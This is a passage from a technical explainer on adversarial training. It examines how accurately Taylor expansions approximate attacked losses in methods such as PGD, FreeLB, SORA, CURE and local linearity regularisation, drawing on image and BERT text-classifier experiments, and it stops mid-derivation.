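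By the same reasoning, FreeLB resembles PGD with a weaker attack. Its penalty is roughly ((k + 1)/2)α‖g‖², which PGD with three steps can match by cutting its step size by a third. In the worked example this brings the PGD loss down to 0.736, close to the FreeLB average of 0.741. So at this level of approximation, the choice between the methods is mostly a choice of perturbation size. (The averaging may have other effects that the approximation doesn't capture, for example on how smoothly training runs.)

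### Why the squares are not second-order terms

The squared perturbations in the split come from the linear terms gᵀδ. The attack makes each step δ proportional to the gradient g, so gᵀδ is proportional to the squared size of δ. In a true second-order expansion, the squared perturbation comes with the Hessian, as ½δᵀHδ. Zhu and colleagues describe the method as a first-order expansion that omits the higher-order terms.

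For the linear loss ℓ(x) = 3x with step size α = 0.1, one step moves the input by 0.3 and raises the loss by 0.9. The split gives the same increase, 0.3²/0.1 = 0.9. Since the Hessian is zero, the whole penalty measures slope.

What the split leaves out is the curvature along each step. To second order, the loss after step t is

ℓ(xₜ) ≈ ℓ(xₜ₋₁) + (1/α)‖δₜ‖² + ½δₜᵀHₜ₋₁δₜ

where Hₜ₋₁ is the input Hessian at the start of the step. In the worked example the Hessian is 1 everywhere, so the omitted terms add up to half of 0.01 + 0.0121 + 0.0146, or 0.0184. That is the entire error. With α = 1 they add up to half of 21, or 10.5, which is again exactly the difference between 32 and 21.5.

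How large can the omission be in general? Gong, Dou and Farnia (2024), in *Structured Gradient-based Interpretations via Norm-Regularized Adversarial Training*, give a standard bound. Suppose the gradient changes by at most L per unit of distance. Then a first-order expansion is wrong by at most L/2 times the squared length of the perturbation. Applying this to each step and adding up gives

error of the split ≤ (L/2)(‖δ₁‖² + … + ‖δₖ‖²) = (αL/2) × penalty

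In the worked example, L is 1 and the error reaches the bound, which is 5% of the penalty for α = 0.1 and 50% for α = 1. The split's accuracy therefore depends on whether α is small compared with 2/L. Zhu and colleagues instead justify the expansion by treating each step as very small relative to the input x. That isn't sufficient, because such a step can still cross a sharply curved part of the loss. They also compare the split with the actual PGD loss on a text model, where the two curves stay close.

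The split captures some curvature indirectly because each step uses a new gradient. The three steps in the example move the input by 0.331 in total. At that point, a linear estimate from the starting point gives a loss of 0.831, the split gives 0.867, and the true loss is 0.886. The new gradients therefore recover about two thirds of the linear estimate's error. The remaining error arises because the split uses the gradient at the start of each step, and the loss gets steeper during the step. Averaging the gradients at the start and end of each step would give the exact answer for any quadratic loss and would need only one extra gradient, at xₖ.

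### Attacks with steps of fixed length

Standard attacks don't take steps proportional to the gradient. The PGD attack of Mądry and colleagues uses only the gradient's sign under an ℓ∞ budget, and FreeLB divides the gradient by its length. *Hybrid Adversarial Defence for Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (2026) uses FreeLB with three normalised steps as a baseline. Zhu and colleagues also give an update with normalisation and projection, but omit both to simplify the derivation. They cite earlier evidence that removing the limit on the perturbation makes models more robust.

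That evidence comes from *Searching for an Effective Defender* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2021), which tested defences for text classifiers. Li and colleagues trained a model on news articles with FreeLB and attacked it with TextFooler, which replaces words with synonyms. Accuracy under attack rose from 30.5% with a budget of 0.01 to 45.8% without projection, while clean accuracy fell only from 95.4% to 94.9%. But they removed only the projection. Their steps still have length α, which they use to show that t steps can move the input by at most tα. Their experiment therefore supports dropping the projection but did not test removing normalisation.

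It is not entirely clear which step Zhu and colleagues used in their experiments. In their algorithm they refer to the step proportional to the gradient, but in one experiment they give the maximum perturbation as kα, which is correct only if each step has length at most α.

The distinction matters because normalisation breaks the formula. A normalised step is

δₜ = α gₜ₋₁/‖gₜ₋₁‖

and its squared length is α² for every model and every input. The sum of squares divided by α is then kα, a constant. Minimising the clean loss plus a constant is just ordinary training, so the formula would imply that adversarial training does nothing.

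The first-order expansion itself still works. Multiplying a normalised step by the gradient gives α‖gₜ₋₁‖, so the correct split is

ℓ(xₖ) ≈ ℓ(x) + α(‖g₀‖ + ‖g₁‖ + … + ‖gₖ₋₁‖)

For a single step, this is the slope term of the earlier ℓ2 expansion, with α in place of ε. FreeLB's weights are the same, but they multiply gradient lengths instead of squared perturbations. For sign steps, ‖g‖₁ replaces ‖g‖, as Lyu and colleagues had found for a single step.

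The loss x²/2 again shows the size of the mistake. The table gives the loss after three normalised steps of size 0.1 from different starting points.

| Start | Clean loss | True final loss | Clean loss + squares/α | Clean loss + α × gradient lengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.080 | 0.305 | 0.065 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.845 | 0.800 | 0.830 |
| 4 | 8.000 | 9.245 | 8.300 | 9.230 |

The squares add 0.3 in every row. This is about right at a start of 1, where the gradient is close to 1, but far too much at 0.1 and far too little at 4.

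Projection causes a different error. Once the perturbation reaches the edge of the budget, the input no longer moves by the full δₜ. Take the original example, with steps proportional to the gradient, and add a budget of 0.2. The input goes from 1 to 1.1, stops at 1.2 instead of 1.21, and then stays there. The true loss is 0.72, but the squares of the attempted steps give 0.865, because the formula counts the third step in full even though it has no effect. Using the distance actually moved fixes this. The general form, which covers any attack, is

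ℓ(xₖ) ≈ ℓ(x) + sum over t of gₜ₋₁ᵀ(xₜ − xₜ₋₁)

and gives 0.71 here.

### Half the penalty in the parameter update

The split approximates the value of the loss after an attack, but training depends on how that value changes with the parameters θ. For steps proportional to the gradient, the split doesn't describe that change correctly.

Take a single step, δ = αg. The loss after it is approximately ℓ(x) + α‖g‖², so it would be natural to expect training to minimise this sum. But adversarial training holds the perturbation fixed while it updates the parameters. With δ fixed, the loss is approximately ℓ(x) + gᵀδ, and only ℓ(x) and g change with θ. Let J be the table of derivatives of g with respect to θ. The derivative of the loss is then

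∇θℓ(x) + Jᵀδ = ∇θℓ(x) + αJᵀg

The derivative of ‖g‖² is 2Jᵀg, so αJᵀg is the derivative of (α/2)‖g‖². The parameter update therefore follows

ℓ(x) + (α/2)‖g‖²

with half the penalty that appears in the loss value.

The toy loss ℓ = θx, with x = 1, θ = 3 and α = 0.1, shows how fixing the perturbation changes the derivative in θ. The input gradient is θ, so the attack moves the input by 0.3 and the loss rises from 3 to 3.9. With the perturbation fixed at 0.3, the derivative is 1.3. If the perturbation can change with θ, the loss after the attack is θ + 0.1θ², whose derivative is 1.6. The clean loss contributes 1 to each derivative, so the penalty contributes 0.3 in the first case and 0.6 in the second. Fixing the perturbation halves the penalty's contribution because it ignores that a smaller θ would make the next attack step shorter.

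The factor disappears for a normalised step. Changing θ can turn the step but can't lengthen it, and because the step already points in the steepest direction, a slight turn doesn't change the loss to first order. The update therefore follows the gradient of ℓ(x) + α‖g‖, which is also the loss value. In the toy example, the step is 0.1 and the derivative is 1.1 whether or not the perturbation is held fixed.

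The difference follows from Danskin's theorem, which justifies holding the perturbation fixed only if it maximises the loss within the budget. On a linear loss, a normalised step of length ε exactly maximises the loss within an ℓ2 budget of ε. A step of αg usually doesn't, because its length depends on the gradient rather than the budget.

It is, however, the best step for an attacker who has no budget but maximizes the gain in loss minus ‖δ‖²/(2α), where δ is the perturbation. Gong and colleagues study such attackers as a way to shape saliency maps, which show how strongly each pixel affects a classifier's output. On a linear loss, the step raises the loss by α‖g‖² and the subtracted term is (α/2)‖g‖², so the net gain is (α/2)‖g‖². Danskin's theorem applies to this net gain, which is why the update contains exactly half of the original penalty.

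Researchers have studied the same effect more closely in sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), a training method that perturbs the parameters instead of the inputs. SAM takes a step to increase the loss, computes the gradient there, and uses it to update the original parameters. *Explicit Eigenvalue Regularization Improves Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2025) writes out the full derivative of the perturbed loss and identifies the factor that SAM drops when it ignores how the step depends on the parameters.

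In *An SDE for Modeling SAM*, Monzio Compagnoni, Biggio and colleagues (2023) approximate SAM with continuous-time equations. Let f be the training loss and ρ the size of the uphill step. When the step is ρ∇f, they prove that the parameters move, on average, down the gradient of f + (ρ/2)‖∇f‖², assuming that the gradient noise does not depend on the parameters. When the step is normalised by the length of the full gradient, they move down the gradient of f + ρ‖∇f‖. These are the same two penalties, including the factor of 1/2. *Neglected Hessian component explains mysteries in Sharpness regularization* (2024) also pairs unnormalised SAM with the squared gradient penalty and normalised SAM with the unsquared one.

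Minimising ‖g‖² directly requires second derivatives, as in double backpropagation. Perturbing the input can avoid this extra computation, because the difference between the parameter gradients at x + δ and at x approximates Jᵀδ. *Understanding Gradient Regularization in Deep Learning* (2022) shows the corresponding equivalence for SAM, whose update matches gradient descent with a penalty computed from such differences when the penalty's coefficient equals the length of the uphill step.

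To avoid second derivatives, Zhu and colleagues replace the sum of squares with the loss at a perturbed input, with learned weights on the steps, and treat the two objectives as equal. Their values do match to first order when the steps are proportional to the gradient. But avoiding second derivatives requires holding the perturbations fixed, so the update contains only half the penalty. For short attacks, this reduces PGD's effective total from k to k/2 and FreeLB's from (k + 1)/2 to (k + 1)/4. The ratio between the methods stays the same, but in both, the penalty has less weight relative to the clean loss than in the published totals.

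The choice of step also changes which examples the penalty affects most. In the earlier logistic example, the gradient has length s‖w‖, where s is the probability of the wrong class. With a normalised step, the penalty is 50 times larger at s = 0.5 than at s = 0.01. With a step proportional to the gradient, it is 2,500 times larger, so examples that the model already classifies confidently contribute almost nothing to the penalty.

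## When does the expansion hold, and when does it break down?

Replacing the true loss with ℓ(x) + gᵀδ + ½δᵀHδ assumes that the loss is twice differentiable at x, that the budget is small enough to keep the terms of order ε³ small, and that the derivatives at the clean input describe the loss everywhere within the budget. Ordinary image classifiers often violate all three assumptions, and the approximation error is largest on the images they classify most confidently.

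### Kinks in ReLU networks

Most image networks use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which returns its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. For a given image, each unit is therefore either on or off. If a perturbation doesn't switch any unit, the network applies a fixed series of linear maps, so its class scores are linear in x. Over the whole input space, the scores are piecewise linear, with kinks where some unit switches.

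Within a piece the loss still curves, because cross-entropy turns the scores into probabilities. Singla, Wallace and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Impacts of High-Order Loss Approximations and Features in Deep Learning Interpretation*, derived the exact Hessian for such networks:

H = W(diag(p) − ppᵀ)Wᵀ

Column i of W is the gradient of class i's score, and p lists the class probabilities. If a perturbation δ changes score i by aᵢ, then δᵀHδ is the variance of the aᵢ, with each class weighted by its probability. A variance is never negative, so the loss never curves downwards within a piece. Yao, Gholami and colleagues proved the same property in *Hessian-based Analysis of Large Batch Training and Robustness to Adversaries* (2018).

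Some attacks look for the maximum of the quadratic. Setting its derivative to zero gives δ = −H⁻¹g, which is a maximum only if the loss curves downwards in every direction. *Hessian-Free Second-Order Adversarial Examples for Adversarial Learning* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2022) uses a step along H⁻¹g, without the minus sign. That step raises the loss where H curves upwards, but it isn't the quadratic's maximum, which then lies at the edge of the budget. The paper reports that its attack beats AutoAttack, so the direction may well be useful, but the quadratic model doesn't explain why.

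The Hessian also contains no information about kinks. In the earlier two-class example, with margin 1, ‖w‖ = 1 and ε = 0.5, the expansion gave 0.472 and the true worst case was 0.474. If the perturbation crosses a kink two fifths of the way along, and the margin falls ten times as fast beyond it, the margin ends at −2.2 and the loss at 2.305. The expansion still gives 0.472 because the derivatives at x haven't changed. If the margin instead rises beyond the kink, ten times as fast as it fell before, the loss ends at 0.022, well below the clean loss of 0.313.

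The difference between gradients at two points, often used to approximate Hv, reflects any kinks between those points. In a ReLU network, it can be far from the true Hv and is often more useful than it.

Smooth activation functions remove the cause of the problem. Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, replaced the ReLUs in an image network with GELUs, which are smooth, and trained both versions with a penalty on the input gradient. The GELU network became about as robust as an adversarially trained one, while the ReLU network lost much of its clean accuracy and gained little robustness.

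### How small is a small budget?

The budget has to be small compared with the distance over which the gradient changes. Yao and colleagues measured both derivatives in a small network that they had trained normally on CIFAR-10. On test images the gradient had a length of 20.41 and the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian was 200.7. At an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, the slope term is then about 10.2, and the curvature term can reach 25.1. A correction more than twice as large as the term it corrects is a sign that the series is useless at that distance. The two terms would balance at a budget of about 0.2, and the expansion needs one well below that. (The gradient and the most curved direction may not coincide, in which case the curvature term is smaller.)

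*Second Order Optimization for Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability* (2020) compares the true worst-case loss with the loss at the perturbation that maximises the quadratic model. The gap between them shrinks as the loss surface becomes more regular, but according to the paper, standard networks can be much less regular than robust ones. The approximation is therefore least reliable for standard networks, which most need robust training.

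### How confidence defeats the expansion

Even when the loss is smooth, the expansion can greatly underestimate the worst-case loss on confident examples. With logistic loss, ‖w‖ = 10 and ε = 0.8, a linear two-class model gives the wrong class a probability of s = 0.00247 on an example with a margin of 6, so the clean loss is 0.0025. The slope term ε s‖w‖ adds 0.020 and the curvature term adds 0.079, for a total of 0.101. But the attack can lower the margin by ε‖w‖ = 8, to −2, where the true worst-case loss is 2.127. The expansion implies that the model still gives the correct class a probability of 90% under attack, but the actual probability is 12%.

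When the margin is large, the loss is close to e⁻ᵐ, so lowering the margin by an amount a multiplies the loss by roughly eᵃ until the margin gets close to zero. The expansion replaces eᵃ with its first three terms, 1 + a + a²/2. For a = 8, these terms give a factor of 41, but the true loss grows by a factor of 859.

Under the same attack, an example with margin 1 has a true loss of 7.00. The second-order expansion gives 8.76, which is 25% too high, whereas for the confident example it was too low by a factor of 21.

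The variance formula has the same problem for classifiers with more than two classes. If one class has nearly all the probability, the variance of the score changes is close to zero, however large the changes are. An appendix to *DLCFT* (2022), a paper on training models on a sequence of tasks, derives the second derivatives of cross-entropy with respect to the scores and shows that they all go to zero as the probability of one class approaches one.

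Singla and colleagues compared first- and second-order perturbations on 1,000 images from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The two nearly agreed on images the network classified confidently and differed on those it was uncertain about. Even when the two orders agree on a confident image, the expansion can be inaccurate. In the margin-6 example, both give exactly the same direction and badly underestimate the loss.

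An image can have a very small gradient and still have an adversarial example. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues attacked a standard ImageNet network with ten-step PGD on 10,000 images. The attack failed on only 25, where the gradient had an average ℓ1 norm of 0.03, compared with 3,021 on the rest. At their budget of 4/255, the slope term for those 25 images would be about 0.002 at most. Yet the network's accuracy under AutoAttack was zero, so all 25 had adversarial examples.

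Gradients are even smaller on training images than on test images. In the CIFAR-10 network above, the gradient's length on training images was 0.05, about 1/400 of its length on test images. The network classified every training image correctly, but a single-step attack with ε = 0.02 fooled it on 52% of them. A gradient penalty at those images would have had almost nothing to reduce. *Efficiently Training Low-Curvature Neural Networks* (2022) likewise reports that gradients and Hessians differ in size between training and test images. The difference disappears for a curvature measure that ignores gradient scale.

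### Why training makes it worse

Training makes the formula's errors more harmful because it minimises the formula, and one way to do that is to make the model so confident that the slope and curvature terms vanish.

If a linear model with ‖w‖ = 1 has margin 0.6 on some example, that example stays 0.6 from the decision boundary when all the weights are multiplied by a larger and larger factor, so an attack with ε = 0.8 always succeeds. A factor of 10 gives the margin-6 example.

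| Factor | Margin | Second-order expansion | True worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.794 | 0.798 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 0.861 | 0.913 |
| 5 | 3 | 0.600 | 1.313 |
| 10 | 6 | 0.101 | 2.127 |
| 20 | 12 | 0.0009 | 4.018 |

The model's answers are the same in every row, but its true worst-case loss rises fivefold while the expansion falls almost to zero. The expansion rises slightly at first, so training on this example alone might not increase small weights. But the clean loss on other examples usually will, since larger weights lower the loss wherever the model is right.

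The expansion leads to gradient masking through larger weights, which scale up the scores, as in the earlier example with a factor of 1,000. In 32-bit arithmetic, a margin of about 17 can be enough for the gradient to round to zero.

Ma and colleagues saw this in their experiments. When they computed the derivatives at the clean image, their networks reached nearly 100% confidence and the penalty stopped having any effect. They point out that some point between x and the attacked input always has a Hessian that makes the formula exact, so the expansion itself isn't the problem. In the margin-6 example, that point is about 43% of the way from x to the attacked input.

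Their remedy is to spend half the budget on a one-step attack and expand around the point it reaches. In the example, the first half moves the margin to 2, and expanding there with the other half gives 1.444, which is still too low but much closer than 0.101. The remedy only partly worked in practice, since their network's accuracy was 56% under PGD but only 18% under one of AutoAttack's four attacks.

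### Adversarial training straightens the loss

Training on strong attacks has the opposite effect. Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, measured the largest error that a first-order expansion makes anywhere within the budget:

γ(ε, x) = max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of |ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x) − gᵀδ|

They trained wide residual networks on CIFAR-10 with 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 steps of PGD, then searched for the maximum error, γ, with a separate 50-step attack. At a budget of 8/255, γ was around 10 with one or two training steps and around 0.1 with four or more. An error of 10 in the loss changes the probability of the correct class by a factor of about 22,000, while an error of 0.1 changes it by about 10%.

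These are errors on training images. In addition, γ can fall simply because the loss varies less. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues found gradients 50 to 100 times smaller in adversarially trained ImageNet networks than in standard ones of the same design. A small γ therefore doesn't prove that the surface is straighter relative to its slope.

Comparing single-step and multi-step attacks is a check that doesn't depend on this scale. The single-step attack is optimal when the loss is linear, so a multi-step attack should gain more over it as the loss becomes more curved. In tests by Ma and colleagues, a standard wide residual network had 44.77% accuracy under the single-step attack and 0.03% under 20-step PGD. An adversarially trained one had 55.38% and 45.64%, and going from 20 steps to 1,000 lowered its accuracy by only another 0.7 points. *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice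 versa* (2018) attributes the smaller gap after adversarial training to the drop in curvature, which it also observed directly.

Training on multi-step attacks makes the expansion more accurate by making the loss nearly linear, so the curvature term adds little. The second-order formula could help most at intermediate curvature, where a linear approximation is inadequate but a quadratic one still fits.

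### Catastrophic overfitting

Training on a single-step attack usually makes the loss more linear at first too. Accuracy under PGD then collapses, sometimes within one pass through the data. *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) links this collapse to the error of the linear approximation and proposes a penalty on that error.

Teymourian and colleagues offer a more specific explanation. A single-step attack of fixed size tests the network at only one distance from each image. The network can reduce its training loss by becoming confident at that distance, without correcting its mistakes nearer the image. The loss then rises as the input moves away from x, peaks, and falls before the step ends. Because the attack jumps past the peak, it produces an input that the network classifies easily, sometimes with a lower loss than the clean image. Training on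 such inputs leaves the peak in place, and PGD finds it by taking shorter steps.

When a collapsed network trained at 8/255 was tested with single-step attacks of different sizes, its accuracy dropped sharply at a step of 2/255 but stayed high at 6/255. On a nearly linear loss surface, the larger step would have done more damage.

In a ReLU network, this mechanism requires kinks. The loss is convex within one linear piece, so a step along the sign of the gradient always raises it. If an attacked input has a lower loss than the clean one, the step must therefore have crossed at least one kink. This assumes that any normalisation layers are held fixed, which isn't quite true during training. Comparing gradients before and after the step can give warning of the collapse, whereas the exact Hessian at x would not.

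Teymourian and colleagues propose PertAlign, the cosine of the angle between those two gradients. It takes almost no extra computation, because the attack already needs the gradient before the step, and the backward pass used to update the parameters also gives the gradient after it if continued one layer further, to the input.

Write the step as αv. For small α, the gradient after it is g + αHv. The part of αHv along g only changes the gradient's length, while the perpendicular part turns it by an angle of about α‖(Hv)⊥‖/‖g‖. The cosine of a small angle φ is about 1 − φ²/2, so

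1 − PertAlign ≈ (α²/2) · ‖(Hv)⊥‖²/‖g‖²

During single-step training on CIFAR-10, PertAlign began to fall at batch 3,775. Accuracy under the single-step attack and accuracy under PGD did not visibly diverge until around batch 3,825. An older measure, which compares the gradient at x with the gradient at a randomly perturbed copy of x, started to fall at about the same time as PertAlign, and three others reacted later.

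The small-step formula assumes PertAlign is near 1, so it can't describe the collapse, where PertAlign falls almost to zero. The cosine is still a valid direct measurement there, but it misses errors that come only from a change in the gradient's length. In the margin-6 example, the gradient points the same way before and after the attack, so PertAlign is exactly 1, but the gradient grows 356-fold and the expansion is wrong by a factor of 21.

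### A step size from two gradients

SORA, their training method, uses a related quantity that does register changes in length. Let p = sign(g), and let g′ be the gradient after a step of αp. Along this direction the quadratic model is the earlier ℓ∞ expansion, with α in place of ε. If the loss curves downwards, the peak is at α* = −‖g‖₁/(pᵀHp). The two gradients give pᵀHp ≈ (pᵀg′ − ‖g‖₁)/α, and substituting this yields

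α* = α/(1 − v), where v = pᵀg′/‖g‖₁

If v is 1 or more, the loss isn't flattening out, and the method takes the largest step allowed. In practice, Teymourian and colleagues replace the α in the numerator with a constant, 0.02, and cap the step at twice the budget, or 16/255. With these settings, the step drops below the cap only when v is less than about 0.68. At v = 0, the step is 0.02, or about 5/255.

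SORA also averages v over recent batches, giving the newest a weight of 5%, and applies the result to the next batch. A measurement's influence halves in about 14 batches, which is fast enough to use a 50-batch warning. SORA then draws a separate step for every pixel value, uniformly between 0 and α*, so that the network can't adapt to a single distance.

On CIFAR-10, the rule almost always chose the maximum step, so the second-order part had little effect. With batches of 128 images, SORA reached 79.90% clean accuracy and 48.64% under ten-step PGD. N-FGSM, a single-step method that starts from stronger random noise, reached 79.05% and 48.73%.

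The rule mattered much more on PathMNIST, a set of small images of colorectal tissue. The table shows results at a budget of 8/255 for PathMNIST and ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. AAER penalises attacked inputs with unusually low loss.

| Method | PathMNIST clean | PathMNIST AutoAttack | ImageNet-100 clean | ImageNet-100 AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-step attack | 36.54% | 0.42% | 15.98% | 0.00% |
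| N-FGSM | 74.86% | 1.90% | 49.38% | 15.52% |
| AAER | 81.43% | 1.89% | 48.26% | 17.18% |
| SORA | 84.88% | 35.54% | 57.26% | 18.56% |

In a test on PathMNIST, removing the step-size rule lowered accuracy under ten-step PGD from 45.56% to 17.23%. However, Teymourian and colleagues used PathMNIST to set the constant in the rule, and raising that constant from 0.02 to 0.05 lowered PGD accuracy to 19.90%. They also searched for better settings for the competing methods, but found none that worked on both PathMNIST and the standard datasets. The ImageNet-100 results are probably a fairer guide to SORA's performance on new data. There, SORA gains 8 to 9 points of clean accuracy over N-FGSM and AAER, but only 1 to 3 points of robustness.

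### What one training curve can show

For text models, the direct evidence is a single plot. Zhu and colleagues trained BERT on SST-2, a set of film-review sentences labeled positive or negative, and plotted the PGD loss alongside their approximation, the clean loss plus the squared perturbations. The two curves stay close for about 800 iterations, and they call the effect of the omitted terms negligible. At their usual batch size of 128, those iterations cover about one and a half of the ten passes through the data, so the plot probably leaves out the later stages of training, when the model is more confident.

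The plot makes a large error in the average loss unlikely, at least for this model and attack. But both curves include the clean loss, which could account for most of their height. Suppose the clean loss is 0.30, the PGD loss 0.36 and the approximation 0.33. The curves would then be within 10% of each other, even though the approximation misses half of the increase. Plotting only the increases over the clean loss would have been a much stricter test.

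Errors can also cancel out in an average, such as an overestimate at margin 1 and an underestimate at margin 6. Even if the losses match, their derivatives with respect to the parameters, which training uses, may not. If the attack normalised its steps, the squares would add the same constant for every sentence, so a close match would be partly luck.

### Word swaps

Even an accurate expansion in embedding space may not describe the attacks used against text models. When TextFooler swaps a word, that word's embedding jumps to that of its replacement, and the other embeddings stay the same. Adversarial training instead moves all the embeddings by small amounts. The gradient at the original word predicts the effect of a swap only if the loss is nearly linear all the way to the new word, and training on small perturbations doesn't guarantee that.

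The number of swaps also matters. Zhu and colleagues note that attacks typically limit swaps to a share of the words, such as 20%. That is about three words in an average SST-2 sentence, but about 40 in an average review from IMDB, a set of longer film reviews.

Their results for ordinary PGD training show how unevenly robustness carries over from embeddings to words. The table gives BERT's accuracy under TextFooler.

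| Dataset | Average length in words | Standard training | PGD training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 17 | 8.14% | 12.96% |
| IMDB | 201 | 24.48% | 26.31% |
| AG News | 40 | 20.50% | 37.20% |

The gain is about 5 points on SST-2, 2 on IMDB and 17 on AG News, a set of news articles. Text length could explain the small gain on IMDB, but not why the gain is so much larger on AG News than on SST-2.

Training on actual word swaps works far better against this attack. When Zhu and colleagues added TextFooler's altered sentences to the SST-2 training data, their method's accuracy under TextFooler rose from 16.06% to 52.5%. Some of that gain comes from using the same attack in training and testing, and they suspect that this training would also inflate results against other attacks that use the same lists of replacement words.

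## Can a model be trained on the expansion instead of on attacks?

The attack takes up most of the compute in adversarial training. Ten-step PGD adds ten forward and ten backward passes through the network for every batch, and the resulting model may resist only attacks of that kind. An expansion could in principle avoid both problems, because it replaces the attacked loss with a formula in the gradient and the Hessian that training can minimise directly. However, most of the methods that have withstood strong attacks still evaluate the network at points other than the clean image, often at one found by a short attack.

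### Penalising the slope

The simplest formula keeps only the slope term. For an ℓ∞ budget it is ℓ(x) + ε‖g‖₁, which Lyu and colleagues derived in 2015. Training on it takes one forward and two backward passes per batch, while training on ten-step PGD takes eleven of each.

Ma and colleagues tested this penalty on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-10, a small image network, at a budget of 8/255. The network trained with the penalty classified 74.43% of images correctly when they were clean and 23.65% under 20-step PGD. The same network reached 80.64% and 42.86% with adversarial training, so the slope penalty was worse on both measures.

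The activation function may be part of the reason. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues got a gradient penalty to work about as well as adversarial training on ImageNet, but only with smooth activations, and Ma and colleagues used ReLUs.

### Penalising the curvature

*Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* started from the observation that adversarial training makes the loss surface straighter, and asked whether straightening it directly would make a network robust. The paper's argument uses the quadratic model. Suppose the loss must rise by c before the classifier makes a mistake. A perturbation of ℓ2 length r raises the quadratic model by at most ‖g‖r + ½κr², where κ is the largest eigenvalue of H. Setting this equal to c and solving for r gives a distance within which the model predicts no mistakes:

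r = (‖g‖/κ) · (√(1 + 2κc/‖g‖²) − 1)

With ‖g‖ = 1 and c = 1, this distance is 1 if the loss is straight, 0.5 if κ = 4 and 0.33 if κ = 12. So for a given slope, more curvature means a smaller perturbation is enough. The distance is exact when the gradient points in the most curved direction. On CIFAR-10, the average cosine between the two directions was 0.43 for a standard network and 0.90 after adversarial fine-tuning. Two random directions would give about 0.02.

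The paper's method, CURE, would ideally penalise the sum of the squared eigenvalues of H. That sum equals the average of ‖Hz‖² over random vectors z with independent standard normal entries, because zᵀH²z averages to the trace of H². Sampling many directions is slow, however, and only a few eigenvalues are large. CURE therefore uses one direction that is likely to be highly curved, the sign of the gradient scaled to length 1, and replaces Hz by a difference of gradients:

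penalty = ‖∇ℓ(x + hz) − ∇ℓ(x)‖²

These are essentially the two gradients that PertAlign compares. PertAlign measures the angle between them, and CURE penalises their difference.

CURE computes its second gradient at a distance h from the input. The paper sets h to 1.5 and states that pixel values run from 0 to 255. On that scale, the step would change each of the 3,072 values by only 0.03 of a level. On a scale from 0 to 1, it would change each by 6.9 levels, close to the budget of 8, and the second gradient would be computed near where a single-step attack would land. The 0-to-1 scale is more plausible, because the method is meant to measure how the gradient varies over a neighbourhood.

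CURE fine-tunes a network for 20 epochs after ordinary training. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10, with 20-step PGD at 8/255 as the attack.

| Network and test | Ordinary training | CURE | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, clean | 94.9% | 81.2% | 79.4% |
| ResNet-18, PGD | 0.0% | 36.3% | 43.7% |
| WideResNet, clean | 94.6% | 83.1% | 87.3% |
| WideResNet, PGD | 0.0% | 41.4% | 45.8% |

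The WideResNet's accuracy fell only slightly under 100-step PGD, to 41.1%, and was 44.5% under a gradient-free attack, so there is little sign of gradient masking. Reducing curvature along one direction seems to give most, but not all, of the robustness of adversarial training. Qin and colleagues rebuilt CURE with a smooth activation function and measured 45.43% accuracy under a stronger attack, but Ma and colleagues could not reproduce the published results with either the public code or their own.

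CURE checks the curvature near each training image. *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) instead bounds how fast the network's derivative can change anywhere in the input space. If no layer can stretch distances, the bound is the sum of the layers' curvature constants, which takes little enough compute to penalise during training. Training can instead reward the network for each correctly classified image according to the distance within which the bound rules out a mistake. The bound accounts for steep regions near x even when the surface is flat at x itself. But it requires smooth activations, since the derivative of a ReLU network jumps at every kink.

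### Penalising the error of the straight line

Qin and colleagues took a more direct approach. Their measure γ, introduced earlier, is the largest error that the first-order expansion makes anywhere within the budget. For any permitted perturbation δ, the triangle inequality gives

ℓ(x + δ) ≤ ℓ(x) + |gᵀδ| + γ

Their method, local linearity regularisation, searches for the perturbation δ* with the largest error and then minimises

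ℓ(x) + λ₁γ + λ₂|gᵀδ*|

with two weights chosen by hand. This objective is not quite the bound it comes from, even with both weights at 1. The worst perturbation for the loss may differ from δ*, so a true bound would need the full slope term ε‖g‖₁ in place of |gᵀδ*|.

The clean loss stays in the objective at full weight. Unlike the Hessian at x, γ depends on the actual loss at points away from x. In the margin-6 example, the actual loss at the attacked input is 2.127, while the second-order expansion gave 0.101 and the linear approximation gives 0.022. The error γ is therefore about 2.1, so training would have a large penalty to reduce.

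Penalising γ alone can be enough. For cross-entropy, Qin and colleagues show that |gᵀδ| is at most √(2γ/p), where p is the probability of the correct class, if a quadratic approximation holds. Reducing the curvature at a correctly classified image therefore also limits the slope, which may be why CURE works without a slope penalty. In the experiments, adding the slope term still helped on some datasets, especially ImageNet.

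Finding δ* takes an inner search similar to PGD but much shorter. On ImageNet at 4/255, Qin and colleagues used two steps instead of the 30 in their adversarial training, and training took 7 hours instead of 36 on the same 128 chips. Clean accuracy rose from 69.2% to 72.7%, and accuracy under a strong attack rose from 39.7% to 47.0%. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, a wide residual network reached 86.28% clean accuracy and 52.81% under their strongest attack, compared with 85.27% and 49.79% for adversarial training.

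On CIFAR-10, ordinary adversarial training with two attack steps produced a jagged loss surface and 0% accuracy under the strongest attack, while using two steps to search for the largest linear error, γ, gave 44.50%. A likely reason is that a short attack can miss high loss values when the loss surface bends, whereas the search for γ is a search for those bends.

The advantage disappeared at a budget of 16/255. At that budget, local linearity regularisation needed ten steps and reached 51.2% clean accuracy, against 64.1% for adversarial training. Both networks classified only about 6% of attacked images correctly. Ma and colleagues also report that another group failed to reproduce the method's results.

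### SOAR and the augmented Hessian

Ma and colleagues wanted a penalty derived from the whole second-order expansion. Their method, the second-order adversarial regulariser (SOAR), first combines slope and curvature in a single matrix. Append a 1 to the perturbation, so that δ′ = (δ, 1). Let A be the matrix with H in its upper left block, g down the right side and along the bottom, and 1 in the last corner. Multiplying out gives

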